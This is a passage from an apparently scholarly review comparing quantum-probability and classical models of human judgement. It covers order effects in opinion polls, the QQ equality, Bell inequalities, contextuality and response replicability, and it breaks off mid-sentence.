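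Pothos and Busemeyer objected that avoiding Dutch books requires people to maximise money, whereas most people dislike risk. Hahn replies that the bets could just as well have stakes in personal utility. A person may have good reason to pay for certainty, but a sure loss still doesn't benefit them.

### The defence from limited capacity

Even if classical reasoning is the ideal, people may not have the time or memory for it. Blutner and beim Graben base their argument on such limits. They start from a mind with several perspectives, each of which obeys classical logic. If the mind lacks the capacity to combine them all into one classical picture, the resulting structure can be a quantum one. Pothos and colleagues, like Wang and Busemeyer, point out that incompatible representations need fewer dimensions, and they suggest that people may use them as shortcuts. They cite Agnoli and Krantz's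 finding that brief training in the algebra of sets makes the conjunction fallacy less common, as one would expect if people can build the fuller picture with some help.

*Bayes or Heisenberg* (Tresp, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops a computational model of perception and memory. The model uses ordinary probabilities instead of quantum amplitudes, and in a special case its update is exactly Bayesian. When the model considers only a limited set of known symbols, its update differs from the Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation then becomes too large to carry out, while the model's stays manageable. This supports the use of approximations, but a model without amplitudes can't show that interference is a useful approximation.

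These arguments apply better to pairs of questions, where incompatibility reduces the number of dimensions needed, than to Ellsberg's urn. All four of Ellsberg's bets already use the same three axes. Changing the state between comparisons doesn't remove any of these axes, and it takes more computation than staying in the ground state.

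## The classical reply: a disturbed state need not be a quantum state

Researchers who argue for quantum models usually compare them with Bayesian ones. This comparison is too narrow, as the example of the sleeping baby shows, because checking on her changes how she lies but her position still has ordinary probabilities. Tull and Ozawa work out what classical models can do if they include such changes. Their objection comes from within the field, since Ozawa has also developed quantum models of judgement.

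### Answers that change an ordinary state

Tull and Ozawa describe each decision with an instrument, a rule that covers both the outcome and what happens to the state. A classical instrument works on a finite set of hidden states, and a person is in exactly one of them at any moment. For a person in state s, the instrument gives the probability of each combination of an outcome x and a next state s′:

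P(x, s′ given s)

Some instruments are more restricted than others:

- A Bayesian instrument leaves the state alone. The answer may involve chance, and it tells an observer something about the state, but it doesn't alter it.
- A Markov instrument first changes the state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The outcome then depends on the new state.
- A deterministic instrument involves no chance. The current state fixes both the outcome and the next state.

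Unlike Bayesian instruments, deterministic ones can produce order effects. In one of Tull and Ozawa's examples, the hidden state is "yes" or "no" and determines the answer to both questions, but answering B also reverses it. A person who starts in the state "yes" answers yes to both questions if A comes first. If B comes first, the same person says yes to B and then no to A.

### Why a classical model always exists

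A classical model with a slightly larger memory can reproduce a quantum model's predictions exactly. To match the plane example with the yes axes at 30 and 75 degrees, a Markov model needs only three hidden states, because the last answer is all it has to store.

| Current state | Probability of yes to A | Probability of yes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has asked anything yet | 0.75 | 0.067 |
| The last answer was yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
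| The last answer was no | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After each answer, the person moves to the state for that answer. Two yes answers then have a probability of 0.375 if A comes first and 0.033 if B comes first, as in the quantum model. Fitting other data would only require changing the six numbers in the table. Tull and Ozawa give a model of this kind for the 1997 poll on Clinton and Gore.

Their theorem extends the idea to sequences of any fixed length. The hidden state becomes a full record of the questions and answers so far. The probability of the next answer is the frequency of the record with that answer added, divided by the frequency of the record without it. For three answers, this gives:

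P(x₁) × [P(x₁, x₂) / P(x₁)] × [P(x₁, x₂, x₃) / P(x₁, x₂)] = P(x₁, x₂, x₃)

Everything cancels except the observed frequency, so the model fits perfectly. The only condition on the data is that the frequencies of earlier answers don't depend on which questions come later. Quantum models also require this. It should hold in any well-run experiment, unless participants know in advance what they will be asked.

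The model needs a memory that grows quickly with the number of answers. If two yes-no questions alternate, it needs 3 states for two answers and 1,023 for ten. The three-state version also wrongly predicts that a person who says yes to A and is immediately asked A again will say yes only half the time. Tull and Ozawa fix this with nine states, which record whether each question has been answered yes, answered no or not yet answered.

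### Pondering and changes of perspective

A classical model can represent a pondering context as an instrument with only one possible outcome, which is how Tull and Ozawa treat changes between decisions. For example, when someone compares f1 with f2, Ellsberg's urn could move from a neutral state to one in which black balls are scarce, and the comparison would be added to the record.

Changes of perspective may also seem to need the rotations of quantum theory. In a hypothetical example from the quantum literature, a man and a woman are choosing a car, and the man has a probability of only 0.03 of picking the Cadillac. When he imagines the choice from the woman's perspective, a rotation changes his state and the probability becomes 0.671. If he settles on the Cadillac from her perspective and the reverse rotation returns him to his own, he picks it for himself with probability 0.5. The probability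 that he picks it from both perspectives is therefore 0.671 × 0.5 = 0.336, far above the original 0.03.

A Bayesian model can't do this with a reversible change of perspective, because switching perspective and then switching back leaves everything as it was. Tull and Ozawa show that a more general classical model can. They make two copies of every hidden state, one for each perspective, and switching perspective swaps the copies. Answering in one copy can change the state the person returns to. They prove that any classical model of two decisions can take this form, so a change of perspective is not evidence that the state is a vector.

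### What the models forbid

Defenders of quantum models can reply that a model that can fit any data predicts nothing. Two yes-no questions asked in both orders give six independent frequencies, three for each order, and the three-state model has six free parameters to fit them. A quantum model consisting of an arrow and two pairs of axes in the plane has only two free angles, so it can't fit most sets of frequencies. Tull and Ozawa accept much of this. They write that their classical models essentially store the data, and that a projection model explaining a large dataset with very few parameters would be compelling evidence for the quantum approach.

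Simple quantum models do rule out some patterns that occur in experiments. In one experiment, people judged whether a face belonged to a "good guy" or a "bad guy" and then chose to attack or withdraw. If the model represents each answer as a single axis in a plane, the probability of attacking after "good" and the probability of attacking after "bad" must add up to 1. For narrow faces they were 0.41 and 0.63, which add up to 1.04. For wide faces they were 0.35 and 0.52, which add up to only 0.87, so the simplest model fails. A model with more dimensions can fit these results, but it rules out fewer patterns.

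Quantum models also lose some of their simplicity when they have to explain several effects together. Tull and Ozawa show that neither projections nor a wider class of quantum measurements called POVMs can produce order effects while people also stick to their earlier answers. *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) showed that more general quantum instruments can combine the two effects. In this construction the projections for the two questions commute, so the order effect comes entirely from how answering changes the state.

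In 2021 the same two researchers published a model that also satisfies the QQ equality. Tull and Ozawa point out that it is equivalent to a deterministic classical one. Each person has a stored answer to A, a stored answer to B and one of three dispositions. Answering a question reports the stored answer to it and may change the other one:

- With the first disposition, the other answer stays as it is.
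- With the second, it becomes the opposite of the answer just given.
- With the third, it becomes the same as the answer just given.

The QQ equality holds for any mix of such people because the order of the questions does not affect whether a person's two answers match. The answers never match under the second disposition, always match under the third, and match under the first if the stored answers did. The model fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75 per cent. With 12 hidden states it is not a simple model, but no choice of parameters could make it fit a poll that broke the QQ equality. Classical models can therefore rule out some poll results too. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a simpler classical rule, in which people sometimes repeat their first answer, satisfies the equality exactly.

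### Random errors in memory

Another classical account does without a changing state. The cognitive scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people estimate a probability by recalling episodes and counting how many fit, but misread each episode with some probability d. If the true share is p, the average estimate is

(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = d + (1 − 2d)p

Errors therefore push estimates of low probabilities up and estimates of high ones down. Costello and Watts also assume that people make more errors with combined events. This assumption can explain the Linda problem. Suppose the true shares are 0.02 for "bank teller" and 0.01 for "feminist and bank teller", with error rates of 0.10 and 0.15. The average estimates are then 0.116 and 0.157, so the combination looks more probable than "bank teller" alone.

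Costello, Watts and Christopher Fisher tested this account against the quantum one in 2018. Quantum modellers had assumed that people consider a cause before its effect. Someone judging "heavy rain and a flood" would therefore project the belief state onto "heavy rain" first, and a further projection can only shorten the arrow. The combination could then seem more probable than the flood, but never more probable than the rain. Random errors can produce both mistakes, and in the experiments people made both about equally often. The quantum model also requires people's estimates to satisfy certain identities of probability theory, while the noise account predicts that they will deviate from them by a particular amount. The estimates deviated as the noise account predicted.

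The result about causes counts against the quantum rule only if we also assume the rule about order. A quantum modeller could drop that assumption, but the model's predictions would then be less precise. The noise account can't explain order effects by itself, because random misreading doesn't depend on which question comes first. It needs some further mechanism, such as one question bringing certain memories to mind.

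### Two questions at once

Since classical models can fit any sequence of decisions, Tull and Ozawa look for stronger evidence in decisions that people make about two things at once. Suppose someone answers one question about each of two stimuli, either A or A′ about the first and either B or B′ about the second. In a classical parallel model, each stimulus has its own part of the hidden state, and the answer about it depends only on that part and the question asked. The two parts may be correlated from the start.

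Write M(A, B) for the probability that the answers to A and B match. Every classical parallel model satisfies a Bell inequality, named after the physicist John Bell:

0 ≤ M(A, B) + M(A′, B) + M(A′, B′) − M(A, B′) ≤ 2

To see why, imagine a person with an answer ready for all four questions. If A matches B, B matches A′ and A′ matches B′, then A must also match B′, and the total is 3 − 1 = 2. Every other combination of answers gives 0 or 2, so the average over many people lies between these limits. A quantum model can go outside them, with totals from about −0.41 to 2.41, if its two parts are entangled, meaning that their joint state can't be built from separate states for each part.

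A related inequality for a single question asked at different times is a weaker test. Under this inequality, the first and third answers can differ no more often than the first and second differ plus how often the second and third differ. Tull and Ozawa show that this follows from assuming that asking the question doesn't disturb the person. A classical counterexample is a person who keeps an opinion from one occasion to the next but reverses it if nobody asks on the middle occasion. The first and third answers then always differ when the middle question is skipped, while consecutive answers never differ when both questions are asked.

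The Brussels group has reported many violations of the original inequality with combined concepts. In one experiment, people chose two directions as the best example of "two different wind directions". One direction came from the pair north/south (A) or east/west (A′), and the other from north-east/south-west (B) or south-east/north-west (B′). Two first-named or two second-named directions counted as a match. The probability of a match was 0.20 for A with B, 0.20 for A′ with B, 0.18 for A′ with B′ and 0.82 for A with B′. Adding the first three and subtracting the fourth gives −0.24, which is below the classical limit of 0.

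But people seem to have picked directions that lay far apart, which required considering both choices together. In the data, 38 per cent preferred north-east to south-west when the other choice was between north and south, but 55 per cent did when it was between east and west. In a parallel model, classical or quantum, the answer to one question can't depend on which question accompanies it, a condition physicists call no-signalling. Data on "the animal acts" and "ring pen" also violate both this condition and the Bell inequality.

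According to Tull and Ozawa, Aerts and his co-workers have replied that data can break the condition without any signalling. Aerts's group also models the two choices as a single entangled measurement of the whole concept, instead of two separate ones. But Bell's theorem doesn't rule out classical models of that form, because a classical instrument for the whole pair can produce the observed frequencies.

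A better test would use two stimuli that people judge independently. Tull and Ozawa suggest a video, with questions about whether the sound was loud or far away and whether the picture was red or natural. The answers would have to satisfy no-signalling and violate the Bell inequality while staying within the quantum limits. Tull and Ozawa know of no such data and suspect that no-signalling may be hard to achieve because mental processes are so interconnected.

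### Subtracting the direct influence of context

Contextuality-by-Default is an attempt to draw conclusions from data that fail the no-signalling condition. Its central principle, set out by Dzhafarov and Kujala (2013) in *A Qualified Kolmogorovian Account of Probabilistic Contextuality*, is to treat answers given under mutually exclusive conditions as different random variables from the outset. The answer to "north-east or south-west?" is therefore one variable when the question is asked with "north or south?" and another when it is asked with "east or west?"

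Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues explain the test in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018). For each question, they calculate the highest rate at which its answers in the two contexts could match, given only how common each answer is in each context. If an answer is given 38 per cent of the time in one context and 55 per cent in the other, the maximum is 83 per cent. They then check whether a single joint distribution can reach all these maximums and also reproduce the observed pairs of answers. If one can, the direct influence of context is enough to explain the data, and if none can, they call this true contextuality.

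For four yes-no questions, this means comparing how far the data exceed the Bell limit with how much the shares for each question change between contexts. The wind data exceed the limit by 0.24. The shares change by 0.09, 0.02, 0.17 and 0.06, or 0.34 in total. Since 0.34 is larger than 0.24, the data show no true contextuality.

Kang shows that two questions asked in two orders exhibit true contextuality only if the rates of disagreement in the two orders differ by more than the combined order effects on the two questions. Data that satisfy the QQ equality exactly therefore cannot show true contextuality. Basieva and colleagues report that an earlier analysis found no true contextuality in Wang and Busemeyer's large collection of question pairs. *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing* (2025) uses the same distinction to warn against treating every context effect as evidence of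 true contextuality.

Cervantes and Dzhafarov reported the first clear case of true contextuality in human choices in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (2017). Participants read about four characters from Andersen's story, then chose a character and a matching description. Each person saw only one of four pairs of choices. No fixed set of answers could be right for all four pairs. For example, choosing Gerda over the Troll requires choosing "beautiful", then the Snow Queen over the old Finn woman, then "evil", and finally the Troll over Gerda, which contradicts the first choice.

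Basieva and colleagues followed this with six experiments on 6,192 people, and five of the experiments showed true contextuality. In one, a fictional Alice orders two courses out of three and wants one to be high in calories and the other low. Three courses can't all differ when there are only two options, so fixed preferences again can't explain the choices. There was also direct influence, since 65 per cent chose cake over coffee alongside a starter but only 34 per cent alongside a main course, though it was too weak to explain the whole pattern.

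These results don't require quantum theory. The test uses only classical probability, and Basieva and colleagues say that ordinary psychological models can produce contextual data. Correct answers in the Snow Queen experiment would give a Bell total of 3, above both the classical limit of 2 and the quantum limit of 2.41.

*Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences* (Yearsley and Halliwell, 2019) describes an obvious way to order Alice's meal, by choosing one course at random and then taking the opposite option for the other. Each option is then equally popular in every context, so the test finds no direct influence and the strongest possible contextuality, even though the first choice has plainly determined the second. Yearsley and Halliwell attribute the problem to a measure that detects only changes in averages. Choosing soup and choosing salad shift the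 choice of main course in opposite directions, so the two effects cancel out.

In *Relating Causal and Probabilistic Approaches to Contextuality* (2019), Jones proves that this holds in general. Data are contextual in Dzhafarov and Kujala's sense exactly when every causal model of them must include hidden influences that run in opposite directions for different hidden states. Physicists can exclude some hidden influences by placing two measurements so far apart that no signal could travel between them in time. Yearsley and Halliwell doubt that psychologists can ever do the same. Their doubt would also apply to Tull and Ozawa's video experiment, because the same person judges both the sound and the picture.

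## Order effects in opinion polls and the QQ equality

In September 1997, Gallup asked about a thousand Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. Clinton got a yes from 50 per cent of people when he came first and 57 per cent when he came second. Gore got 68 per cent when he came first and 60 per cent when he came second. The gap between them was 18 points in answers to the first question but only 3 points in answers to the second.

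The QQ equality concerns how often a person's two answers disagreed. Wang and Busemeyer left out anyone who did not answer yes or no to both questions, about one person in eight. Among the rest, the answers disagreed with probability 0.221 when Clinton came first and 0.225 when Gore came first. The order changed each man's rating by 5 to 10 points in this group but barely changed the rate of disagreement.

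### Four kinds of order effect

The survey researcher David Moore used this poll and three others in 2002 to illustrate four kinds of order effect. In a consistency effect, the two ratings are closer together when each question is asked second than when each is asked first. In a contrast effect, they are further apart. In an additive effect, both ratings are higher when their questions are asked second, and in a subtractive effect, both are lower. The table gives Wang and Busemeyer's figures, which count only people who answered both questions.

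| Effect | Question | Yes when first (%) | Yes when second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (1997) | Is Bill Clinton honest? | 53.5 | 58.8 |
| | Is Al Gore honest? | 76.2 | 66.7 |
| Contrast (1995) | Is Newt Gingrich honest? | 47.6 | 40.9 |
| | Is Bob Dole honest? | 68.7 | 71.4 |
| Additive (1996) | Do many white people dislike black people? | 41.6 | 53.9 |
| | Do many black people dislike white people? | 46.1 | 56.0 |
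| Subtractive (1999) | Should Pete Rose be eligible for the Hall of Fame? | 66.2 | 53.9 |
| | Should Joe Jackson be eligible for the Hall of Fame? | 48.3 | 35.6 |

The 1996 poll offered the answers "only a few", "many" and "almost all", and the last two count as yes.

The quantum model can produce all four patterns, but it doesn't predict which one a poll will show. That depends partly on the similarity index h, which Wang and Busemeyer calculate from the answers themselves. For Clinton and Gore, they get an h of 0.840 from one order effect and 0.842 from the other. They take the high value to mean that people saw the two men as alike, which was also Moore's explanation. The close match is another way of stating the QQ equality, so it isn't separate evidence for the model.

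### How closely the equality holds

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on Moore's four polls and on two laboratory experiments of their own. In one experiment they repeated the questions about racial hostility, and in the other they asked people whether they favoured affirmative action for racial minorities and for women.

For each result, they calculated z, the difference between the two rates of disagreement divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is grounds for rejecting the equality at the usual 5 per cent level.

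| Questions (A and B) | People | Disagreement, A first | Disagreement, B first | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | 879 | 0.221 | 0.225 | −0.11 |
| Gingrich and Dole | 814 | 0.403 | 0.406 | −0.09 |
| White and black hostility | 945 | 0.179 | 0.198 | −0.74 |
| Rose and Jackson | 968 | 0.342 | 0.191 | 5.30 |
| White and black hostility, laboratory | 224 | 0.353 | 0.278 | 1.22 |
| Affirmative action, laboratory | 224 | 0.203 | 0.160 | 0.83 |

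Five of the six datasets pass the test of the QQ equality. The laboratory results support it only weakly, because with so few people even a difference of 0.076 could be due to chance. The larger polls are more informative, but in a poll the size of the one on Clinton and Gore, the test would still miss a true difference of 0.055 about half the time.

The equality can hold even when question order changes people's answers a good deal. When people were asked about Gore before Clinton, the share saying yes to both questions was 7.3 points higher than in the reverse order, and the share saying no to both was 7.6 points lower. These changes nearly cancelled, so the total share giving the same answer to both questions hardly changed.

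In the 1996 poll on racial hostility, the order of the questions mainly affected people who said yes to one question and no to the other. When the question about white people came first, 16.1 per cent said yes only to the second question and 1.7 per cent only to the first. In the other order, 13.8 per cent said yes only to the second and 6.0 per cent only to the first. More people said yes to a question when it came second, but the total share who gave different answers to the two questions stayed about the same.

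Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) then ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 72 datasets, 70 of them from national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants. They reported strong support for the equality, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues agree that it held throughout these data.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues report that 66 of the 72 datasets come from surveys the Pew Research Center ran between 2001 and 2011. In 26 of these surveys, people said whether they approved of the president's performance and whether they were satisfied with the state of the country. In another 15, they rated the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. These two pairs of questions account for 41 of the 72 datasets, so the evidence covers fewer topics than there are datasets.

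Asking about the president first can have a large effect on how satisfied people say they are with the country. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a poll from December 2008 in which 88 per cent of people said they were dissatisfied with the country just after rating George W. Bush, compared with 78 per cent of people who had not rated him first. The QQ equality would hold trivially if order made no difference, so polls with large order effects are the most useful tests of it.

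### The baseball exception

The 72 datasets don't include the poll on Pete Rose and "Shoeless" Joe Jackson, two baseball players barred from the sport's Hall of Fame. Respondents' answers to that poll broke the equality. The poll scored 28.57 on a statistical test, where the threshold for rejecting the equality was 3.84. Wang and Busemeyer looked for the probabilities that best fit the poll while satisfying the equality. These fitted probabilities fell for both players, from 63 to 55 per cent for Rose and from 47 to 39 per cent for Jackson, but the actual falls were larger.

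Wang and Busemeyer attribute the failure to reminders that the interviewers gave before asking about each player. The interviewers said that Rose was ineligible because of charges that he had gambled on baseball, and Jackson because of charges that he had taken money to fix the 1919 World Series. The proof of the equality assumes that only the first answer can change a person's state before the second question, but the reminder given between the two questions could change it too.

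Wang and Busemeyer say their model predicts the failure. But Moore had published the data years earlier, so their explanation is weaker evidence for the model than a prediction made in advance would have been.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi object that Gallup could have put each reminder into the wording of its question. Wang and Busemeyer can reply that information with a lasting effect breaks the proof's assumption whether or not it is part of the question. But that reply makes it harder to say in advance which polls are fair tests, because the wording of almost any question contains some information.

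An experiment could help settle the matter by having interviewers give both reminders before the first question, always in the same sequence. Everyone would then start in the same state whichever question came first, and the model would predict equal rates of disagreement.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi also argue that the baseball poll and the poll on Clinton and Gore are less different than they appear from the QQ equality. Their elastic-band model can fit either poll only with bands that break unevenly, which the Born rule doesn't allow.

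In the elastic model, the difference between the two rates of disagreement is the sum of two parts. One depends on how much of each band can break, and the other on how lopsided the bands are. With the values that Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi fitted, these parts are 0.047 and −0.051 for Clinton and Gore, so they nearly cancel. For the baseball players they are 0.082 and 0.069, which add up to the observed 0.151.

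On this account, the equality held for Clinton and Gore by coincidence. That is plausible for one poll, but similar cancellations would have to occur in dozens of others. The elastic model fits both the baseball and the political data exactly, but it has more adjustable parameters than the data can determine, so the exact fit is weak evidence.

### Where the simplest quantum models fail

If each answer is a single axis in a plane, the stricter reciprocity rule applies, so the second answer should match the first equally often in all four cases below. The poll on Clinton and Gore clearly breaks this rule:

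| First answer | Second answer matches it (%) |
|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | 92 |
| No to Clinton | 62 |
| Yes to Gore | 74 |
| No to Gore | 89 |

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the rule on all 72 datasets. For each one they made all six pairwise comparisons of the four percentages, adjusting the threshold to guard against false alarms from multiple comparisons. At least one comparison failed in 65 datasets, and on average more than three did. The other seven datasets showed no order effect, so a classical model could account for them. Therefore, no dataset both needed a quantum model in the plane and was compatible with one.

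They also tested Elio Conte and colleagues' 2009 model of how people see ambiguous pictures. It failed one of the six comparisons, although the two groups had only 52 and 64 students. This failure matters more than it would for Wang and Busemeyer's model, because Conte and colleagues proposed theirs only with one-dimensional answers.

The results rule out a plane model in which everyone has the same axes, but not models in which people have different axes, or models like Wang and Busemeyer's, in which an answer can have more than one dimension.

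Boyer-Kassem and colleagues want a justification for any added dimensions, as there usually is in physics. Several physical states can belong to one measured value, but a theory usually explains why, and an experiment can separate them. For example, a magnetic field can separate the spin states of a particle. Psychologists would need a comparable way to split a broad answer, such as "honest", into finer ones.

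Satisfying the QQ equality doesn't guarantee that a larger quantum model will fit the data. Kang says it is an open problem which sets of answers a model based on projections can reproduce. So for most of the 72 datasets, the evidence supports one consequence of such models, but researchers still have to specify a model that fits all the answers.

### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging "A and B" to be more probable than A or B alone. The Linda problem is an example. The quantum account explains it by supposing that people silently answer yes to "feminist" before they judge "bank teller".

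The quantum account of the conjunction fallacy requires an order effect. In Busemeyer and Wang's drawing, the probability of answering yes to "feminist" and then yes to "bank teller" is 0.09. In the other order, the probability of two yes answers can't exceed 0.02, because that is the probability of answering yes to "bank teller" when it is asked first. The order effect must therefore be at least 0.07, which is the size of the fallacy in this example.

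Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, tested the quantum account of the fallacy by asking people the two yes-no questions in both orders. They used the Linda story and others like it, on paper and on computers, with and without payment. They checked the answers for the order effect, the QQ equality and the reciprocity rule, the first two of which apply to models with any number of dimensions. They found that the results conflicted with the models' predictions and concluded that the account fails.

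The quantum account treats the estimated chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller as the probability of answering yes to two questions in turn. A defender who replies that a yes-no answer is a coarse measure of what someone thinks would therefore need a new rule connecting estimates with answers. On this reply, a person who gives Linda a 9 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller may say no to "bank teller" in either order.

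Other experiments have found order effects and the conjunction fallacy together. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood's study of political judgements. People thought a candidate more likely to win the nomination if they learned of a defeat before a victory than if they learned of the victory first. They also commonly rated a combination, such as winning both a primary and the nomination, as more probable than one of its parts.

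These results fit the quantum account, but they concern the order in which people receive news. Many classical theories also predict that recent news has more influence. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the order of a person's own answers, which is closer to the mechanism supposed to cause the fallacy.

### Repeating the first answer

*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* calls the QQ equality "a falsifiable signature of quantum-like structure". Wang and Busemeyer similarly argue that Bayesian and Markov models don't generally satisfy it. This is true of those classes as a whole, but some classical models satisfy the equality, and Tull and Ozawa's theorem implies that a classical model can reproduce any of these polls.

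Kang gives a particularly simple one. Each person has some probability of saying yes to A and some probability of saying yes to B. On the second question, the person repeats the first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers as if that question had come first. Write P(A) and P(B) for the shares who say yes when each question comes first. The shares in second place are:

Yes to A = rP(B) + (1 − r)P(A)

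Yes to B = rP(A) + (1 − r)P(B)

The answers can disagree only if the person doesn't repeat, so the probability of disagreement is:

(1 − r) × [P(A)(1 − P(B)) + P(B)(1 − P(A))]

Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged, so the QQ equality holds exactly.

With r = 0.4, the model fits the published ratings of Clinton and Gore well. When the question about each man is asked second, it predicts 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50 = 57.2 per cent for Clinton and 60.8 per cent for Gore. The actual figures were 57 and 60.

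This simple version overestimates the rate of disagreement. Applied to the shares among people who answered both questions, the formula gives 0.29, while the observed rates were about 0.22. However, the formula assumes that everyone has the same tendencies, and people who trusted Clinton were probably also more likely to trust Gore.

Kang proves that a mixture of groups satisfies the QQ equality if each group does and the mix is the same in both question orders. Suppose half of the respondents say yes to Clinton with probability 0.81 and to Gore with probability 0.97, and the other half with probabilities 0.26 and 0.56. With r = 0.4 for everyone, the rate of disagreement falls to 0.221. The predicted ratings when each is asked about second are 63 per cent for Clinton and 67 for Gore, compared with 59 and 67 among people who answered both questions. The 4-point gap for Clinton is within sampling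 error. The groups are invented to match the poll, but they show that repetition and differences between people can together explain the poll results without quantum theory.

### What repetition cannot explain

If everyone has the same repetition rate, asking a question second moves its rating towards the other question's rating. This can't produce a contrast effect, in which the ratings move apart. It also can't produce an additive or subtractive effect, because one rating must rise by as much as the other falls.

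The model also predicts that the order effect grows with the gap between P(A) and P(B). Kang cites a test of this prediction from the supplement to Wang and colleagues' study. The test found a correlation of only 0.04, so the gap was almost no help in predicting the size of the order effect.

Contrast becomes possible if the rate of repetition differs between people. Suppose 10 per cent of people say yes to Gingrich with probability 0.9 and to Dole with probability 0.2. These people repeat their first answer with probability 0.7, and nobody else repeats theirs. Gingrich's share of yes answers then falls by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9 percentage points, when he comes second, and Dole's rises by the same amount when he does. The QQ equality still holds, but the order effect no longer depends on the overall gap between the two ratings. The correlation of 0.04 is therefore evidence against a single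 shared rate, but not against every model with repetition.

Even then, a mixture of this kind cannot produce additive or subtractive effects, because the two changes always add up to zero. Another classical model, the one by Ozawa and Khrennikov described earlier, can produce them. In that model, some people change their stored answer to the second question to the opposite of the answer they have just given.

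Suppose that in the 1996 poll on racial hostility, 11 per cent of people have "no" stored for both questions but reverse their second answer in this way. Whichever question comes first, they answer no and then yes, which raises the share of yes answers to each question when it is asked second. If everyone else gives their stored answers, and the share of people with each combination is chosen to fit the data, the model comes within about one percentage point of all eight observed frequencies and satisfies the QQ equality exactly.

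The psychologists David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder also published classical accounts of these order effects in 2018, but classical models don't satisfy the equality automatically. Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.5 for question A and 0.7 for question B when each is asked first. People then repeat a yes on the second question with probability 0.5 and a no with probability 0.3, and otherwise answer it independently. The two answers disagree with probability 0.32 when A comes first and 0.28 when B does, which violates the equality. To satisfy it, a classical modeller has to assume some symmetry in how people carry over their answers, and should have a psychological reason for that assumption. In the projection model, the equality follows from the model's rules for any state and any two questions.

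Approximate symmetry may be enough to explain the polls. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues simulated processes in which people partly revise their answers, and found that the two rates of disagreement differed by less than 0.015. The median sample size across the 72 datasets was 741 people, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.03. One survey of that size couldn't distinguish such a process from one that satisfies the equality exactly, though many surveys together could if the differences tended to go in the same direction.

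### Quantum measurements that break the equality

A poll that violates the equality wouldn't rule out every quantum model, because the proof assumes that each answer corresponds to a projection. POVMs, a wider class of measurements, can be imprecise, so asking the same question twice in a row need not give the same answer.

*Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making* (Lebedev and Khrennikov, 2018) gives an example of two such measurements that break the equality. The printed calculation uses some operators where it needs their square roots, so the probabilities don't add up to 1. Once this is corrected, the answers disagree with probability 0.409 in one order and 0.480 in the other, so the equality still fails. Kang's numerical trials suggest that imprecision alone doesn't break the equality. It held in every trial where the imprecision affected yes and no equally, and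 failed in some, but not all, of the trials where it affected them unequally.

Lebedev and Khrennikov also show that adding a third dimension can turn their measurements into projections, which restores the equality. They interpret the added dimension as a wider context for the questions. But the two versions can't be equivalent descriptions of the same poll, because the original predicts different rates of disagreement in the two orders and the three-dimensional version predicts equal rates. Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* presents the equality as a restriction on "simple quantum models". A modeller who switches to POVMs after a failed test gives up the prediction that made the projection model testable.

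## Do answers survive another question?

The polls on question order record only two answers. Asking question A again after question B tests another part of the projection model. If answering B disturbs the state left by the answer to A, some people should answer A differently the second time. When the axes for A and B are 45 degrees apart, the model predicts that half of all respondents would change their answer.

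Answers to many questions seem to survive another question. Someone who says that Bill Clinton is honest, and then answers a question about Al Gore, would probably still say Clinton is honest if asked again. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, expected this property, called replicability, to hold for a large class of questions, though not all. A person who says she wants to eat a chocolate bar may change her answer after a question about losing weight, but it would be much odder for her to change her answer about whether she likes chocolate.

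Khrennikov and his co-authors were "almost certain" of this but knew of no systematic study. *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I* (2016) described replicability as not yet clearly confirmed by experiment. According to *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, there is very little evidence that people repeat an answer even when asked the same question twice in a row.

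### Why projections rule out perfect repetition

As before, S is the state, and A and B are the projections onto yes to each question. Suppose that everyone who answers A, then B, then A again gives the same answer to A both times. After yes to A and yes to B, the probability of no to A must be zero:

(1 − A)BAS = 0, so BAS = ABAS

After no to A and yes to B, the probability of yes to A must also be zero:

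AB(1 − A)S = 0, so ABS = ABAS

It follows that BAS = ABS. The squared length of BAS is the probability of yes to A and then yes to B, and the squared length of ABS is the probability of yes to B and then yes to A, so the two probabilities are equal. The same holds for the other pairs of answers, so the order effect disappears.

Khrennikov and colleagues proved this for a state and all nearby states, in which case A and B must commute. *Nondistributivity of human logic and violation of response replicability effect* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2022) showed that a single state is enough, as in the proof above.

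POVMs, which allow imprecise answers, don't help. Khrennikov and colleagues proved that a POVM whose answers always repeat immediately must consist of projections, which brings back the original problem. Adding a unitary change between the questions doesn't help either, because answers repeat immediately only if this change leaves their probabilities unchanged.

People may repeat an answer because they remember giving it. Khrennikov and colleagues accept this possibility, but they don't think it solves the quantum model's problem, because if ordinary memory explains the repeated answer, a reminder could explain the order effect, and neither would need quantum theory. They add that some classical theories, such as random utility models, have the same difficulty. In these models, people draw a new random value for each option every time they choose, so the models also predict changed answers.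 Researchers who test them put filler questions between repetitions to make people forget their earlier choices.

### How many people would have to change their answers?

The proof excludes perfect replicability, but a projection model may need only a few people to change their answers. In the plane, if the axes for A and B are at an angle δ, the share who change their answer to A after answering B is

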